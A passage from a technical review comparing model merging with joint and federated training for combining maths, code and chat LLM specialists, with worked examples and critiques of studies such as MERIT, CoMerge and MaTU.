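This follows from the triangle inequality and holds for every merging method. The paper's introduction gives a larger minimum, Δ² × d/(2(d+1)) for hidden states with d entries, which is close to Δ²/2. However, the proof uses that figure as a maximum, so some weighted average does at least that well. Even this weaker result requires hidden states to change linearly as the weights move from one specialist to another. The researchers infer this linearity from the low training loss of the specialists and their averages, but models with equal losses can have very different hidden states.

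The minimum is correct, but it applies to a merged model that has to imitate every specialist on every input. The company only needs the model to imitate the maths specialist on maths problems and the code specialist on code. A model that can tell these inputs apart could have a hidden state of 0 on maths problems and 4 on code, matching the relevant specialist without distortion on each. The minimum also holds for any single model, including a jointly trained one, so it is not a reason to prefer joint training to merging. It does fit the WNLI failure, where several tasks have inputs that look alike but need different answers.

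### A merge that beat joint training

The method in *Decentralized Instruction Tuning*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, starts from the opposite situation. One team holds all the data and chooses how to divide it so that merging works well. The method is called MERIT, and its steps are:

1. At the starting weights, compute an average gradient for each task from up to 200 examples.
2. Calculate the cosine between every pair of task gradients.
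3. Use principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to find the main axes of disagreement among the tasks.
4. Split the tasks in half along the first axis, split each half along the second, and so on. Three axes give eight groups with about equal numbers of examples.
5. Fine-tune a copy of the starting model on each group, with no communication between the copies, which the researchers call branches.
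6. Average the branches once, weighting each by its number of training tokens.

Conflicting tasks mostly end up in different branches. Gradient projection, the obvious alternative, would need about 816 gigabytes of memory to hold separate gradients for 136 tasks on a model with 3 billion parameters.

The researchers tested MERIT on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that reads images and text, with 136 image-and-text tasks. They scored it on eight standard benchmarks:

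| Model | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 53.7 |
| Joint training, one pass over the data | 54.3 |
| Joint training, two passes | 54.7 |
| Random split into eight groups, merged | 54.5 |
| Average of two models, each trained on all the data | 55.4 |
| Average of four models, each trained on all the data | 54.9 |
| MERIT, two groups | 55.2 |
| MERIT, four groups | 55.7 |
| MERIT, eight groups | 57.0 |

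MERIT with eight groups beat one pass of joint training in all five seeds, although both processed the same data once. Merging models trained on random splits into two, four or eight groups scored 54.4 to 54.6, so splitting and merging alone added almost nothing. Averaging two models trained on all the data removes some of the randomness of training. It added about a point with twice the training compute, and slightly beat MERIT with two groups.

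Two benchmarks account for about four fifths of the 2.7-point gain. On reading text in images, MERIT scored 75.2 and joint training 68.0, but random splitting into eight groups already reached 73.7. On open-ended questions about pictures, MERIT mostly kept an ability the starting model already had, scoring 52.0 against the starting model's 53.2, while joint training scored 41.9. The joint model had learned to give very short answers, such as "love" when asked why a film scene was significant.

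That may simply be because the jointly trained weights moved further during training. After one pass, they were 2.6 times as far from the starting weights as the merged weights were. Moving the joint model partway back towards its starting weights might also recover some of the lost ability, but none of the baselines includes this.

The advantage was also smaller in other experiments. On a 7-billion-parameter model with 1.6 million examples, MERIT with four groups scored 0.1 to 0.5 points higher than joint training in three seeds. On 66 text-only tasks, which are closer to the company's tasks, MERIT with four groups scored 58.4 and the random split scored 58.3. Joint training scored 57.6 after one pass and 58.3 after two. Merging matched two passes of joint training, and choosing the groups by conflict made hardly any difference.

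### What the MERIT theorem guarantees

The theorem behind MERIT compares the merged model with its branches, and the derivation is short:

1. Write each branch as θᵢ = θ̄ + dᵢ, where θ̄ is the weighted average of the branches. The weighted average of the deviations dᵢ is then zero.
2. Assume that the loss L on the whole mixture is quadratic, with a Hessian H that has no negative curvature. Then L(θᵢ) equals L(θ̄), plus the gradient at θ̄ times dᵢ, plus ½ dᵢᵀHdᵢ.
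3. Take the weighted average over the branches. The gradient terms cancel because the deviations average to zero, which leaves:

mean branch loss − merged loss = ½ × (the weighted mean of dᵢᵀHdᵢ)

The right-hand side is a variance that measures how widely the branches are spread, with more weight on directions in which the loss has higher curvature. It is never negative, so the merged loss is never higher than the mean of the branch losses.

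The one-weight example for maths and chat shows how weak this guarantee is. The two specialists, at θ = 1 and θ = −1, have total losses of 2 and 18, with a mean of 10. The merged model, at θ = 0, has a total loss of 5. The combined curvature is 9 + 1 = 10 and the variance of the two weights is 1, so the formula correctly gives a difference of ½ × 10 × 1 = 5. The merged model is still much worse than the maths specialist or the joint optimum.

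The experiments fit this interpretation. In one check, four branches had losses between 1.99 and 2.47, and the merged model had a loss of 1.97. On the full training mixture, however, the merged model's loss after one pass was 1.17, compared with 0.56 for joint training. MERIT's advantage on the benchmarks must therefore come from better generalisation rather than a better fit to the training data.

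The theorem also doesn't explain why the conflict-based split beats a random one. The paper's argument is that separating conflicting tasks increases the variance, and therefore the gain from merging. But the proof treats each branch as taking one step down the mean gradient of its own tasks. Averaging these steps gives one joint step, as in federated averaging, so every balanced split produces the same merged model. The gain looks larger for the conflict-based split only because its branches are worse before merging. The 2.5-point difference between the splits must come from what the one-step approximation leaves out, presumably how the gradients change over thousands of steps.

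On the 7-billion-parameter branches, TIES had an average score of 50.4, compared with 55.5 for plain weighted averaging. The researchers suggest that each branch carries information the others lack, so trimming discards information that no other branch can replace.

### Merging two specialists

*Training-free LLM Merging for Multi-task Learning* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares merged models with both the specialists and a joint model. Its method, Hi-Merging, works on two specialists at a time. It first trims and shrinks each task vector as a whole, keeping only the largest changes. Then, for each layer, it measures how much removing a task's change lowers the score and how much adding that change to the pretrained model raises it.

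If merging a layer hurts both tasks, the method keeps only the more useful of the two changes. If it hurts one task, the method trims and shrinks the change responsible. If it hurts neither, the method leaves the merged layer as it is. The method needs no gradient training, but it does need many evaluations.

They fine-tuned Qwen2-7B-Instruct with adapters on medical multiple-choice exams and on open questions to doctors, in English and Chinese. In the first comparison, the two specialists answered exam questions in different languages:

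| | English exam | Chinese exam |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist for that exam | 59.1 | 88.6 |
| Joint model | 60.1 | 88.2 |
| Plain average | 59.6 | 88.7 |
| Hi-Merging | 60.2 | 89.1 |

Plain averaging has an averaging gap of −0.5 on the English exam and +0.5 on the Chinese one, so it performs about as well as joint training. Hi-Merging is better than both by less than a point. In the second comparison, Fu and colleagues merged an exam specialist with a question-answering specialist in the same language. The average improvement over the pretrained model was 27.1% with Hi-Merging, 26.2% with plain averaging and 25.2% with joint training.

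Fu and colleagues also searched a grid of trimming and scaling values for the merges, so Hi-Merging got more tuning than a single joint run does. The more reliable result is that plain averaging did no worse than joint training when the two specialists shared a subject and an adapter method. When Fu and colleagues merged a medical model with a maths model, accuracy fell slightly in both subjects, from 79.0 to 77.5 on grade-school maths and from 64.9 to 63.7 on the English medical exam.

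### Does a larger model merge more easily?

A larger model has more room for each task to change different weights, which should leave less to fight over. Seo, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Prediction and Planning via Conflict-Aware Disjoint Parameter Training*, measured this in small models that steer a robot through crowds. One task is to predict where people will walk, and the other is to plan the robot's path. For each task they marked the half of the weights that fine-tuning had changed most, then computed the overlap:

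overlap = (weights marked for both tasks) / (weights marked for at least one)

The overlap between the two sets of weights was 42.6% in a model with 0.87 million parameters, 38.8% with 3.2 million and 36.9% with 7.0 million. The paper describes this decline as mild, but two random halves of the weights would overlap by 33.3%, because they would share a quarter of all the weights and cover three quarters between them. The excess over chance therefore fell from 9.3 percentage points to 3.6. Larger models did use more separate weights, although the largest here is still a thousand times smaller than a typical language model.

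In these models, the planning specialist's average position error was 0.40 metres and the prediction specialist's was 0.50. Merging them with task arithmetic raised the errors to 0.94 and 0.99, and TIES was only slightly better. To test whether the overlap was to blame, Seo and colleagues trained the specialists on separate halves of the weights, chosen during training by the size of each task's gradients. Task arithmetic then gave errors of 0.59 and 0.58. Adding only the largest 1% of each task's changes gave 0.40 and 0.60, so planning recovered fully and prediction partly. This is decent evidence that overlap causes some of the increase in error, and the company could try this training method if it trains its own specialists.

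For language models, *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) found that merging worked better with larger versions of Google's PaLM-2, and that merges of the large instruction-tuned versions performed nearly as well as the specialists. *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) merged nine specialists and found that the average loss fell from 0.739 at half a billion parameters to 0.430 at 32 billion. Part of that drop occurs because larger models have lower losses even without merging.

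The GLUE results are less encouraging. With plain averaging, the Qwen models' mean merging loss rose from 13.7% at 3 billion parameters to 17.4% at 7 billion and 19.0% at 14 billion, while the loss for the three T5 models fell with size, from 29.0% to 20.0%. Size may well help when tasks compete for weights, but it can't help when the merged model has no information about which labels a task uses.

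### Why the studies disagree

The total gap between a merged model and the specialists is the joint gap plus the averaging gap, and these studies measured different parts of it:

| Study | What it merged | Compared with | Scored on | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Eight specialists, one task each | Specialists | Each specialist's own task | 14 to 29% worse |
| *Decentralized Instruction Tuning* | Eight branches, many tasks each | Joint model | General benchmarks | 2.7 points better |
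| Fu and colleagues | Two medical specialists | Specialists and joint model | Each specialist's own task | About equal to both |

Cao and colleagues measured only the total gap. They trained no joint model, so their results don't show whether joint training would have kept the scores on WNLI and QQP. They would need that comparison to support their claim that some tasks are incompatible. If a joint model did well on all eight tasks, then a single set of weights could handle them, and the losses would come from merging.

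The MERIT experiments measured something close to an averaging gap, but they used general benchmarks and had no specialist model for any of the 136 tasks. The merged model could be far worse than specialists on dozens of those tasks and still beat the joint model on the benchmarks. Each branch had also learned from a broad mixture of tasks, so it was less specialised than a model trained only on WNLI. The two studies don't contradict each other, because a merged model can perform much worse than the specialists and still beat a joint model.

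The company's own case lies between them, with three quite different tasks and one specialist for each. The closest evidence comes from Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CoMerge*, who merged five specialists built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, including ones for maths, coding and instruction following. As a share of the specialists' scores, the merged models kept:

| | Maths | Coding | Instruction following | Mean of all five |
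|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 97% | 101% | 72% | 91% |
| Task arithmetic, best scale | 96% | 101% | 87% | 95% |
| TIES | 96% | 103% | 85% | 95% |
| CoMerge | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Maths and coding performance barely declined under any of the methods, but instruction following got worse. Increasing the scale λ recovered about half of that loss, which suggests that dilution caused much of it. The company should therefore expect chat to be the weak task in its first merge, and should sweep λ before trying more elaborate methods.

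CoMerge learns how much of each specialist to add in each part of the model, using 1,445 coefficients in total. For 1,000 training prompts per task, Zheng and colleagues collected the specialist's answer and the answer of a simple merged model. They then adjusted the coefficients to make the specialist's answer more likely and the merged model's less likely, keeping all other weights fixed. Reaching the best result took 38 minutes on one GPU. Fine-tuning all the weights on the same data scored about the same and took 2.5 times as much GPU time. With smaller models the method kept less, 97% at 3 billion parameters and 93% at 2 billion. It also needs prompts from every task in one place, which a company merging models from separate data owners may not have.

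## Whether supervised or reinforcement fine-tuning conflicts less

Almost all the merged specialists described so far learned by supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate answers written by a person or another model. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model writes several answers of its own to each prompt and receives a score, called a reward, for each. Training then makes the high-scoring answers more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. For maths and code, a program can check the answers. For chat, the company would need a reward model, trained to predict which replies people prefer.

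### Joint training went well and averaging did not

*SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* compares the two methods on models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters that had already learned to reason step by step. The four tasks were maths, science, logic puzzles and code, with six benchmarks between them. The reinforcement runs used GRPO, an algorithm that judges each answer against the model's other answers to the same prompt. These are the mean scores relative to the untuned model, in points:

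| | 1.5B, supervised | 1.5B, reinforcement | 7B, supervised | 7B, reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | +5.5 | +9.3 | +3.8 | +6.5 |
| Joint model | +5.2 | +8.9 | +4.7 | +5.6 |
| Plain average | −8.7 | +6.1 | −16.0 | +2.5 |
| Joint gap | −0.3 | −0.4 | +0.9 | −0.9 |
| Averaging gap | −13.9 | −2.8 | −20.7 | −3.1 |

The joint gap is less than a point in every column, while the averaging gap ranges from −2.8 to −20.7. Averaging the supervised specialists produces a model worse than the one they started from, even though the supervised joint results suggest little conflict between the tasks. The joint model handles all four tasks with one set of weights, so the loss comes from combining weights that were trained separately.

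The averaged 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 63.2 on 500 maths problems, where the untuned model scored 82.0. Dilution can't explain a loss this large, because shrinking each specialist's changes should leave the average somewhere between the untuned model and the specialists. Adding the task vectors at full size gave a slightly lower mean score than averaging them. The supervised specialists' changes must therefore have harmed the other tasks. In separate runs with adapters, supervised training on science raised the science score by 8.6 points and lowered the logic score from 31.0 to 10.0. On average, supervised training on one task lowered the scores on the others by 5.1 points, while reinforcement training raised them by 2.3.

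Retention, the paper's summary of the merging results, is the merged model's mean accuracy divided by the specialists'. At 1.5 billion parameters, it was 93% for the averaged reinforcement specialists and 67% for the supervised ones. Like merging loss, retention doesn't account for how much the untuned model could already do. That model scores 80% as high as the reinforcement specialists at 1.5 billion parameters and 90% as high at 7 billion. Averaging kept about two thirds of the reinforcement specialists' gains over the untuned model at the smaller size and less than 40% at the larger. TIES, which drops small parameter changes and those that oppose the dominant sign, kept 86% and 78% of the gains.

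The paper's method, Parallel-RL, uses reinforcement learning to train a separate model on each task, then merges the models. Its best version adds up the task vectors and briefly continues reinforcement learning on a set of examples 5% the size of the original training set. This gained 10.7 points at the smaller model size and 8.0 at the larger, more than the specialists gained. The last step trains on all the tasks together, so a company whose data is held by separate owners couldn't do it.

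A short run may be enough because merging seems to make correct answers rarer without removing the model's ability to find them. On most tasks, when the merged model had 16 attempts at each problem, it found a correct answer about as often as the specialists did.

The comparison between methods is imperfect because the two kinds of specialist mostly trained on different datasets, and the supervised runs used a learning rate about three times as high. In one supervised run, a model trained on the four tasks one after another ended 8.3 points below the untuned model, which the researchers attribute to task conflict. But logic lost the most, falling from 31.0 to 11.0, even though it came last and no later task could have overwritten it. Training may have damaged something more general, such as the model's ability to finish a long answer in the required format.

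### Short updates and a cancelled direction

The researchers trace the difference between the methods to the task vectors, which they apparently measured in adapter runs on the smaller model. A supervised task vector had a length of about 7.4, and a reinforcement one about 0.03, roughly 250 times shorter. The cosines between different tasks' vectors were around 0.00001 for reinforcement training and about 0.1 to 1 in absolute value for supervised training, where some pairs, such as maths and code, pointed in opposite directions.

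The length of the task vectors alone could explain much of the difference in merging. Near a specialist model, the loss is roughly quadratic, so a change 250 times shorter in the same direction raises the loss 62,500 times less. The angle between task vectors is less informative, since orthogonal vectors can still interfere.

The paper's theory concerns the angle and strength of the gradients. GRPO computes an update like this:

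1. The model writes G answers to a prompt (16 in these experiments), and each receives a reward.
2. Each answer's advantage Aₖ is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. The advantages in a group therefore always add up to zero.
3. Each answer has a gradient Sₖ, the direction that makes the answer more likely. The update follows the mean of the products AₖSₖ.
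4. Write each Sₖ as the group's mean gradient S̄ plus a deviation δₖ. Since the advantages add up to zero, S̄ cancels and only the deviations are left.

Suppose the model writes two correct and two incorrect answers, with advantages 1, 1, −1 and −1, and their gradients are (10, 1), (10, 2), (10, −1) and (10, 0). Averaging the gradients weighted by advantage gives an update direction of (0, 1), because the shared 10 cancels. Supervised training on the same four answers would use the unweighted mean, (10, 0.5). If another task's gradients also shared a large first entry, supervised training on either task would change the first weight a lot, while reinforcement training on either would not change it.

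From this the researchers derive limits on the inner product of two tasks' gradients:

supervised: |inner product| ≤ M₁M₂

reinforcement: |inner product| ≤ V₁V₂

Mᵢ² bounds the mean squared length of a gradient on task i, and Vᵢ² bounds the mean squared length of a deviation. Supervised gradients had a length of about 7.1 and the deviations about 0.01, so Mᵢ² is roughly 50 and Vᵢ² roughly 0.0001.

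The cancellation is exact for any algorithm that normalises rewards within a group of answers, and the limit on reinforcement gradients follows from it. But a limit of 50 on the inner product of supervised gradients doesn't show that the product is large, since zero is also within the limit. An inner product of +50 wouldn't be a conflict either. The theory shows that reinforcement gradients can have little effect on other tasks, whether helpful or harmful, but not that supervised gradients do harm.

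It also describes gradients computed at the same weights, but specialists have the same weights only at the start of fine-tuning. And with optimisers such as Adam, a small gradient doesn't guarantee a small step.

The paper's own measurements cast doubt on how much the cancellation matters. For the model's own answers, the gradients of two different tasks had a cosine of about 0.001 even before the advantages cancelled anything, so the tasks had hardly any common direction to cancel. The more important difference may be that reinforcement fine-tuning trains the model on answers it already tends to write, which take only small changes to reinforce.

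Reinforcement training doesn't make every pair of tasks compatible. The researchers trained another specialist on logic games such as Sudoku and mazes and merged it with the maths specialist. Maths performance dropped by 4.0% and game performance by 6.0%, and merging games with code caused similar drops. They also found that the best specialist isn't always the best one to merge. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.4 to 0.8, which makes the model's answers more varied, steadily improved the maths specialist, but the merged model's maths score was highest at a temperature of about 0.65.

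### The same comparison on five tasks

Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, compared the methods on maths, code, instruction following, logic puzzles and ranking search results, mostly using Llama-3.1-8B. They merged the specialists two at a time and averaged each task's score over its four pairings. The mean losses relative to the specialists were:

| Merging method | Supervised | Reinforcement (GRPO) |
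|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 26% | 17% |
| TIES | 23% | 7% |
| Task arithmetic | 22% | 8% |
| DARE with TIES | 23% | 7% |

The supervised losses here are larger than the paper's 18 to 22%. The paper uses a specialist mean of 61.5, but the five scores it lists average 65.1.

Reinforcement specialists merged better than supervised ones with every method, though the difference was modest under plain averaging. Logic puzzles account for much of the loss from averaging in both cases. The averaged models lost 65% on puzzles after supervised training and 56% after reinforcement training. Without puzzles, they lost 13% after supervised training and 5% after reinforcement training. When Ren and colleagues used TIES to merge more specialists at once, performance fell gradually for the reinforcement specialists and much more steeply for the supervised ones. The company plans to merge three models,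 so results from pairs may understate the difference it would see.

To separate the effect of the answers' source from that of the rewards, they also trained models by supervised fine-tuning on the model's own successful answers. For maths, the length of the update was 6.50 with ordinary supervised training, 2.36 with supervised training on the model's own answers and 0.78 with reinforcement training. The order was the same for code and instruction following. Most of the shortening came from switching to the model's own answers. Merging models trained on their own answers would show whether this switch also makes averaging safer. The company could try this without building a reinforcement learning pipeline.

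The direction of the other task's weight changes must matter as well as their length. Ren and colleagues moved a specialist's weights towards the merged model and, separately, the same distance in a random direction. The random move barely affected either kind of specialist, but the move towards the merged model clearly hurt the supervised ones. Random moves are a weak comparison, though, because most directions in a large network have little effect on its output.

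Ren and colleagues also argue that reinforcement updates shrink as training succeeds. If all 16 answers to a prompt are correct, they get the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the prompt no longer changes the model. Their proof assumes that the model eventually earns the maximum reward, which it may never do on hard problems. They also overstate the contrast with supervised training, because the average supervised gradient shrinks too as the model fits its data.

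A difference in starting points weakens the comparison. Before reinforcement training, Ren and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on maths, code and instruction-following data so that it could produce usable answers. The reinforcement specialists therefore shared a starting model that already had three of the five skills, and averaging could not remove what they had in common. Puzzles were not in that initial training, and puzzle performance fell by far the most. Ranking is an exception, since it wasn't in the initial training either but its performance fell by only about 2%.

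### Where reinforcement training does conflict

Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, found substantial conflict between two of the company's own tasks, maths and chat. They applied reinforcement training directly to pretrained models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. A program checked the maths answers, and a reward model scored the chat replies. The specialists and the joint models each made two passes over the data for their tasks. The scores for Qwen, averaged over three benchmarks per task, were:

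| | Maths | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist for that task | 61.3 | 47.9 |
| Joint model, equal mix | 58.9 | 38.0 |
| Joint model, projection over the whole gradient | 58.7 | 49.4 |
| Joint model, projection module by module | 60.0 | 50.6 |
| Simple average of models | 59.6 | 6.9 |

The joint gap on chat is −9.9. Changing the mix didn't remove the loss, and even with 90% maths data the joint model was worse at maths than the maths specialist. Training on one task after the other also caused forgetting. After chat and then maths training, the Qwen model scored 41.0 on chat, and the Llama model scored −0.1. (One of the chat benchmarks can give negative scores.)

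To improve the joint runs, Cai and colleagues used PCGrad, which removes the part of each task's gradient that opposes the other's. They applied it separately to each module, such as the attention weights of one layer, so a conflict in one module doesn't alter the gradients of modules where the tasks agree. Over eleven benchmarks, which also covered instruction following and general knowledge, this raised the mean score by 4.5 points for Qwen and 4.3 for Llama compared with ordinary joint training. Removing the opposing parts of the gradients took about 163 seconds of a 30-hour run.

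Most of that gain came from projection in general. Projecting the whole gradient at once raised the same means by 3.8 and 4.2 points, so working module by module added only 0.7 and 0.1. With instruction following as a third training task, the module-level method beat ordinary joint training by 5.3 points on Llama but only 0.4 on Qwen. On Qwen, adding the third task had already raised the ordinary joint model's chat score from 38.0 to 49.3, about as much as projection had. The tables give no variation between seeds, so it is hard to tell how much of this is chance.

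The averaged model is the strongest counterexample to the idea that reinforcement specialists merge safely. It kept nearly all of the maths skill and almost none of the chat skill, with an averaging gap of −31.1 on chat. The maths specialist scored 3.3 on chat, so the average was hardly better at chat than a model that had never trained on it. Yet the module-level joint model beat the chat specialist and came close to the maths specialist, which means that one set of weights can do both tasks well. (One of the averaged model's three chat scores, −24.8, lies outside its benchmark's range of 0 to 100. Two columns are probably swapped, which wouldn't change the mean.)

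### Gradients of unequal length

Joint reinforcement training can also fail because one task dominates the updates. *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* trained models on code, a number puzzle, maths and financial questions in equal proportions. The squared length of the code gradient was up to 15 times that of the maths gradient, but code showed some of the smallest improvements in training reward.

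GRPO's normalised advantages don't prevent this imbalance, because an update also depends on how much each answer's probability changes with the weights. Larger advantages went with longer gradients within a task, but tasks with the same average advantage could have very different gradient lengths. Differences in reward, prompt length or answer length didn't explain the imbalance either.

A large gradient doesn't necessarily mean that a task has much left to learn. For example, if the loss is ½h(θ − a)², the squared gradient is 2h times the loss. If two tasks both have a loss of 1 and their curvatures h are 1 and 15, their squared gradients are 2 and 30, although both losses can fall by the same amount.

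Small-batch noise inflates these lengths, so the researchers split each batch in half, computed a gradient from each half and took the inner product of the two gradients, which on average equals the true squared length. The company can use the same method for its own logs. Specialists trained separately avoid this imbalance, so a poor joint reinforcement run may be weak evidence about whether specialists can be merged.

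### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in several ways, and no experiment has isolated any of them, so these explanations are inferences. The most plausible is that the studies used different kinds of task and reward. Maths, science, logic and code all require careful reasoning followed by an answer that a program can check, whereas a reward model for chat may favour a different style. Cai and colleagues found that maths training usually made the model's choice of words more predictable, while chat training made it more varied, so the two kinds of training may have opposite effects on the same behaviour.

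*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) fits this explanation. It found no significant gradient interference among five domains with checkable rewards, including instruction following and tool use. The logic games are an exception, because they interfered with maths and code even though their answers can also be checked. Checkable rewards are therefore not enough to make tasks compatible.

The starting model probably matters as well. Cai and colleagues started from pretrained models with no earlier fine-tuning, so reinforcement training had to teach the format of an answer as well as the skill. The two merging studies with more favourable results started from models that could already reason or follow instructions, so their specialists had more in common from the start. Training the same maths and chat specialists from an instruction-tuned model would test whether the starting model matters.

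The training budget affects how joint training compares with merging. In *To Mix or To Merge*, a joint run that used fewer GPU hours matched the merged specialists. A joint run of 1,000 steps beat the merge of five 200-step specialists by an average of 4.15 points. Budget is less likely to explain the chat loss that Cai and colleagues found, because they matched the number of passes over each task's data. If they averaged just the two specialists, dilution is also unlikely to explain the averaged model's failure, since *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* averaged four with much smaller losses.

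Some of the disagreement comes from measurement. A retention of 93% looked high even though a third of the specialists' gains had been lost, while a similar loss looks much worse on chat scores that can go below zero.

The company's maths and code tasks resemble the ones that merged well after reinforcement training, and its chat task resembles the one that didn't. If it trains maths and code with reinforcement learning but chat with supervised fine-tuning, it is likely to get task vectors of unequal length, which Tao and colleagues warned about. Ren and colleagues found that the supervised update for instruction following was about six times as long as the reinforcement update for maths. A plain average of these models could damage maths and code while preserving much of the chat style. The company should first merge maths and code alone, then add the chat vector at several scales and check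 the validation scores for all three tasks.

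## Aggregating clients that hold different tasks

So far, one company has held all three datasets. Suppose instead that the maths data belongs to a tutoring firm, the code to a software firm and the chat logs to a retailer, and that none may share its data. The firms can still use federated averaging, with each firm as a client. Researchers call this setting many-task federated learning. Nobody can run joint training, and the server has no test data, so only the clients can evaluate models.

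### What repeated averaging changes

One round of federated averaging gives the same model as merging the specialists. In later rounds, each client starts from the averaged weights instead of the pretrained ones, which repairs some of the damage from averaging.

Repeated rounds of training and averaging remove the dilution without requiring a choice of scale λ. In the earlier two-weight example, the maths loss depends only on x, the chat loss depends only on y, and (1, 1) solves both tasks. After one round, the average is (½, ½). In the second round, the maths client moves x from ½ to 1 and leaves y alone, the chat client moves y from ½ to 1 and leaves x alone, and the average becomes (¾, ¾). The remaining distance to (1, 1) halves every round. With three clients, each training its own weight, it shrinks by a third per round, so about 2% is left after ten rounds.

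If the tasks need different values of the same weight, repetition helps only when the clients train briefly between averages. In the one-weight example, the specialists end at θ = 1 and θ = −1, and the joint optimum is θ = 0.8. With the same starting point and learning rate as before, federated averaging gives:

| Local steps per round | Total loss after one round | θ after many rounds | Total loss after many rounds |
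|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.60 | 0.80 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 2.60 | 0.68 | 1.87 |
| 5 | 3.07 | 0.42 | 2.53 |
| 10 | 3.76 | 0.21 | 3.53 |
| Until each client converges | 5.00 | 0 | 5.00 |

With one local step per round, the clients reproduce joint training but have to communicate after every step. If each client trains until it converges, it ends at the same point wherever it starts, so the average doesn't change after the first round. More local steps reduce communication but move the final model away from the joint optimum.

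### MaTU

Tsouvalas and colleagues designed a method called MaTU for clients that each hold one or more tasks. A client with three tasks would normally have to send three task vectors per round. MaTU compresses them into one "unified" vector plus a little extra information per task, as follows:

1. The client trains an adapter on each of its tasks separately, which gives one task vector per task.
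2. For each weight, the client adds up the changes and takes the sign of the total, as TIES does. It keeps the largest change that has this sign. These changes form the unified vector.
3. For each task, the client makes a mask, which is 1 where the task's own change has the same sign as the unified vector and 0 elsewhere.
4. For each task, the client computes a scale, which is the total size of the task's changes divided by the total size of the unified changes that the mask keeps.

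With the maths, code and chat changes from the TIES example, the chat task works out like this:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat change | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Unified vector | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Chat mask | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rebuilt chat change | 0 | 0.47 | 0.84 | −0.09 |

The scale is 1.4/1.5, or 0.93. The mask protects chat from the large maths change on weight 1, but the chat change on that weight is lost, and the chat change recovered on weight 2 is nearly five times too large.

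The server then combines the clients' vectors task by task:

1. It averages the vectors of the clients that hold a given task, with more weight on clients with more data.
2. Where those clients disagree about a weight's direction, it shrinks the change. If three of five clients moved the weight up and two moved it down, their agreement is (3 − 2)/5 = 0.2, and the server multiplies the change by 0.2. An agreement of 0.4 or more leaves the change at full size.
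3. It measures how similar two tasks are by the share of weights that they move in the same direction. To each task's vector it adds the vectors of its most similar tasks, provided that they agree on more than half of the weights.
4. It builds a new unified vector, masks and scales for each client's own tasks and sends them back.

Tsouvalas and colleagues tested MaTU on eight image-classification tasks, including traffic signs, satellite photos and handwritten digits, with 30 clients, of which a fifth took part in each round. These are the mean accuracies:

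| | One task per client | Several tasks per client |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists, each trained on all of its task's data | 90.2 | 90.2 |
| FedAvg | 64.6 | 51.6 |
| Grouping clients by similarity | 76.7 | 67.6 |
| Personal layers on each client | 82.1 | 48.4 |
| MaTU | 84.3 | 79.5 |

Personal layers work well when a client has one task, since the layers can specialise in it. With several tasks, one set of personal layers has to serve all of them, and the method does worse than FedAvg. MaTU loses only about five points. It also sends 8 million bits per task per round, compared with 20 million for FedAvg, because FedAvg clients send a separate adapter for each task.

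MaTU's advantage over FedAvg is hard to interpret. FedAvg produces one model for all eight tasks, while a MaTU client applies a different mask and scale for each task, which requires knowing which task an input belongs to. With one task per client, the client's unified vector is just its task vector and the mask does nothing. Most of the 20-point advantage may then come from not averaging different tasks together. The comparison doesn't include FedAvg run separately for each task, which would show how much the sign votes and the borrowing from similar tasks add.

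It also doesn't include a model trained jointly on the pooled data, so we can't tell how much of the 25.6-point difference between FedAvg and the specialists is a joint gap and how much is an averaging gap. Part of the difference comes from how the data was distributed, not from having several tasks. The specialists had all of a task's data in one place, while the clients held very uneven shares of its classes, which makes federated averaging harder even on a single task. All eight datasets are public, so a joint run would be easy to add.

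Tsouvalas and colleagues describe MaTU's accuracy as comparable to that of fine-tuning on each task. It was about 6 points lower on eight tasks. In a test with 30 tasks, MaTU kept on average 77% of the specialists' accuracy, while the grouping method kept 53%.

### Averaging the two LoRA factors

Some of the damage in federated runs comes from how the server averages adapters, not from the tasks. Suppose each adapter consists of two numbers, A and B, and its update is their product. Client 1 ends a round with B₁ = A₁ = 1 and client 2 with B₂ = A₂ = −1. Both updates equal 1, so the average update should also be 1. But if the server averages the B's and the A's separately, it gets 0 for both, and the averaged adapter does nothing. Anyone who looked only at the scores would probably attribute the damage to task conflict.

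This can happen because many pairs of factors give the same update. As Chen, Tavallaie and colleagues (2026), in *RBLA+*, point out, the pairs (B, A) and (BG, G⁻¹A) have the same product for any invertible matrix G. In the example, G is −1. In general, if client i has weight pᵢ and a bar marks the weighted mean over clients, then:

mean of the products − product of the means = Σ pᵢ (Bᵢ − B̄)(Aᵢ − Ā)

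Averaging A and B separately gives no error if all clients have the same A or the same B, and the error is small if either factor varies little between clients. In federated training, all clients normally start a round from the same A and B, and Ban and Ji found that A barely changes during training. If two clients have A's of 1.02 and 0.98 and B's of 1.0 and 0.6, the correct average update is 0.804, and averaging the factors separately gives 0.800.

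This may be why correcting the error has helped so little. *CF-LoRA* (Yi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared several federated methods on five GLUE test sets. Averaging the factors gave a mean score of 89.0, and a method that adds the missing part back on the server gave 88.8. On four image datasets, the correction raised the mean from 81.9 to 83.1.

The error is more dangerous if the three firms merge adapters they have already trained from different random starting values, because the A's then have little in common. In that case the server should multiply each pair and average the products. The average can have a higher rank than the adapters. If the firms need a rank-8 adapter to continue training, the server can compute a singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into components ordered by size, and keep the eight largest. Some methods instead keep the first eight columns of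 B and rows of A, but Chen and colleagues show that two adapters with the same product can then give different results, because the order of the columns and rows is arbitrary.

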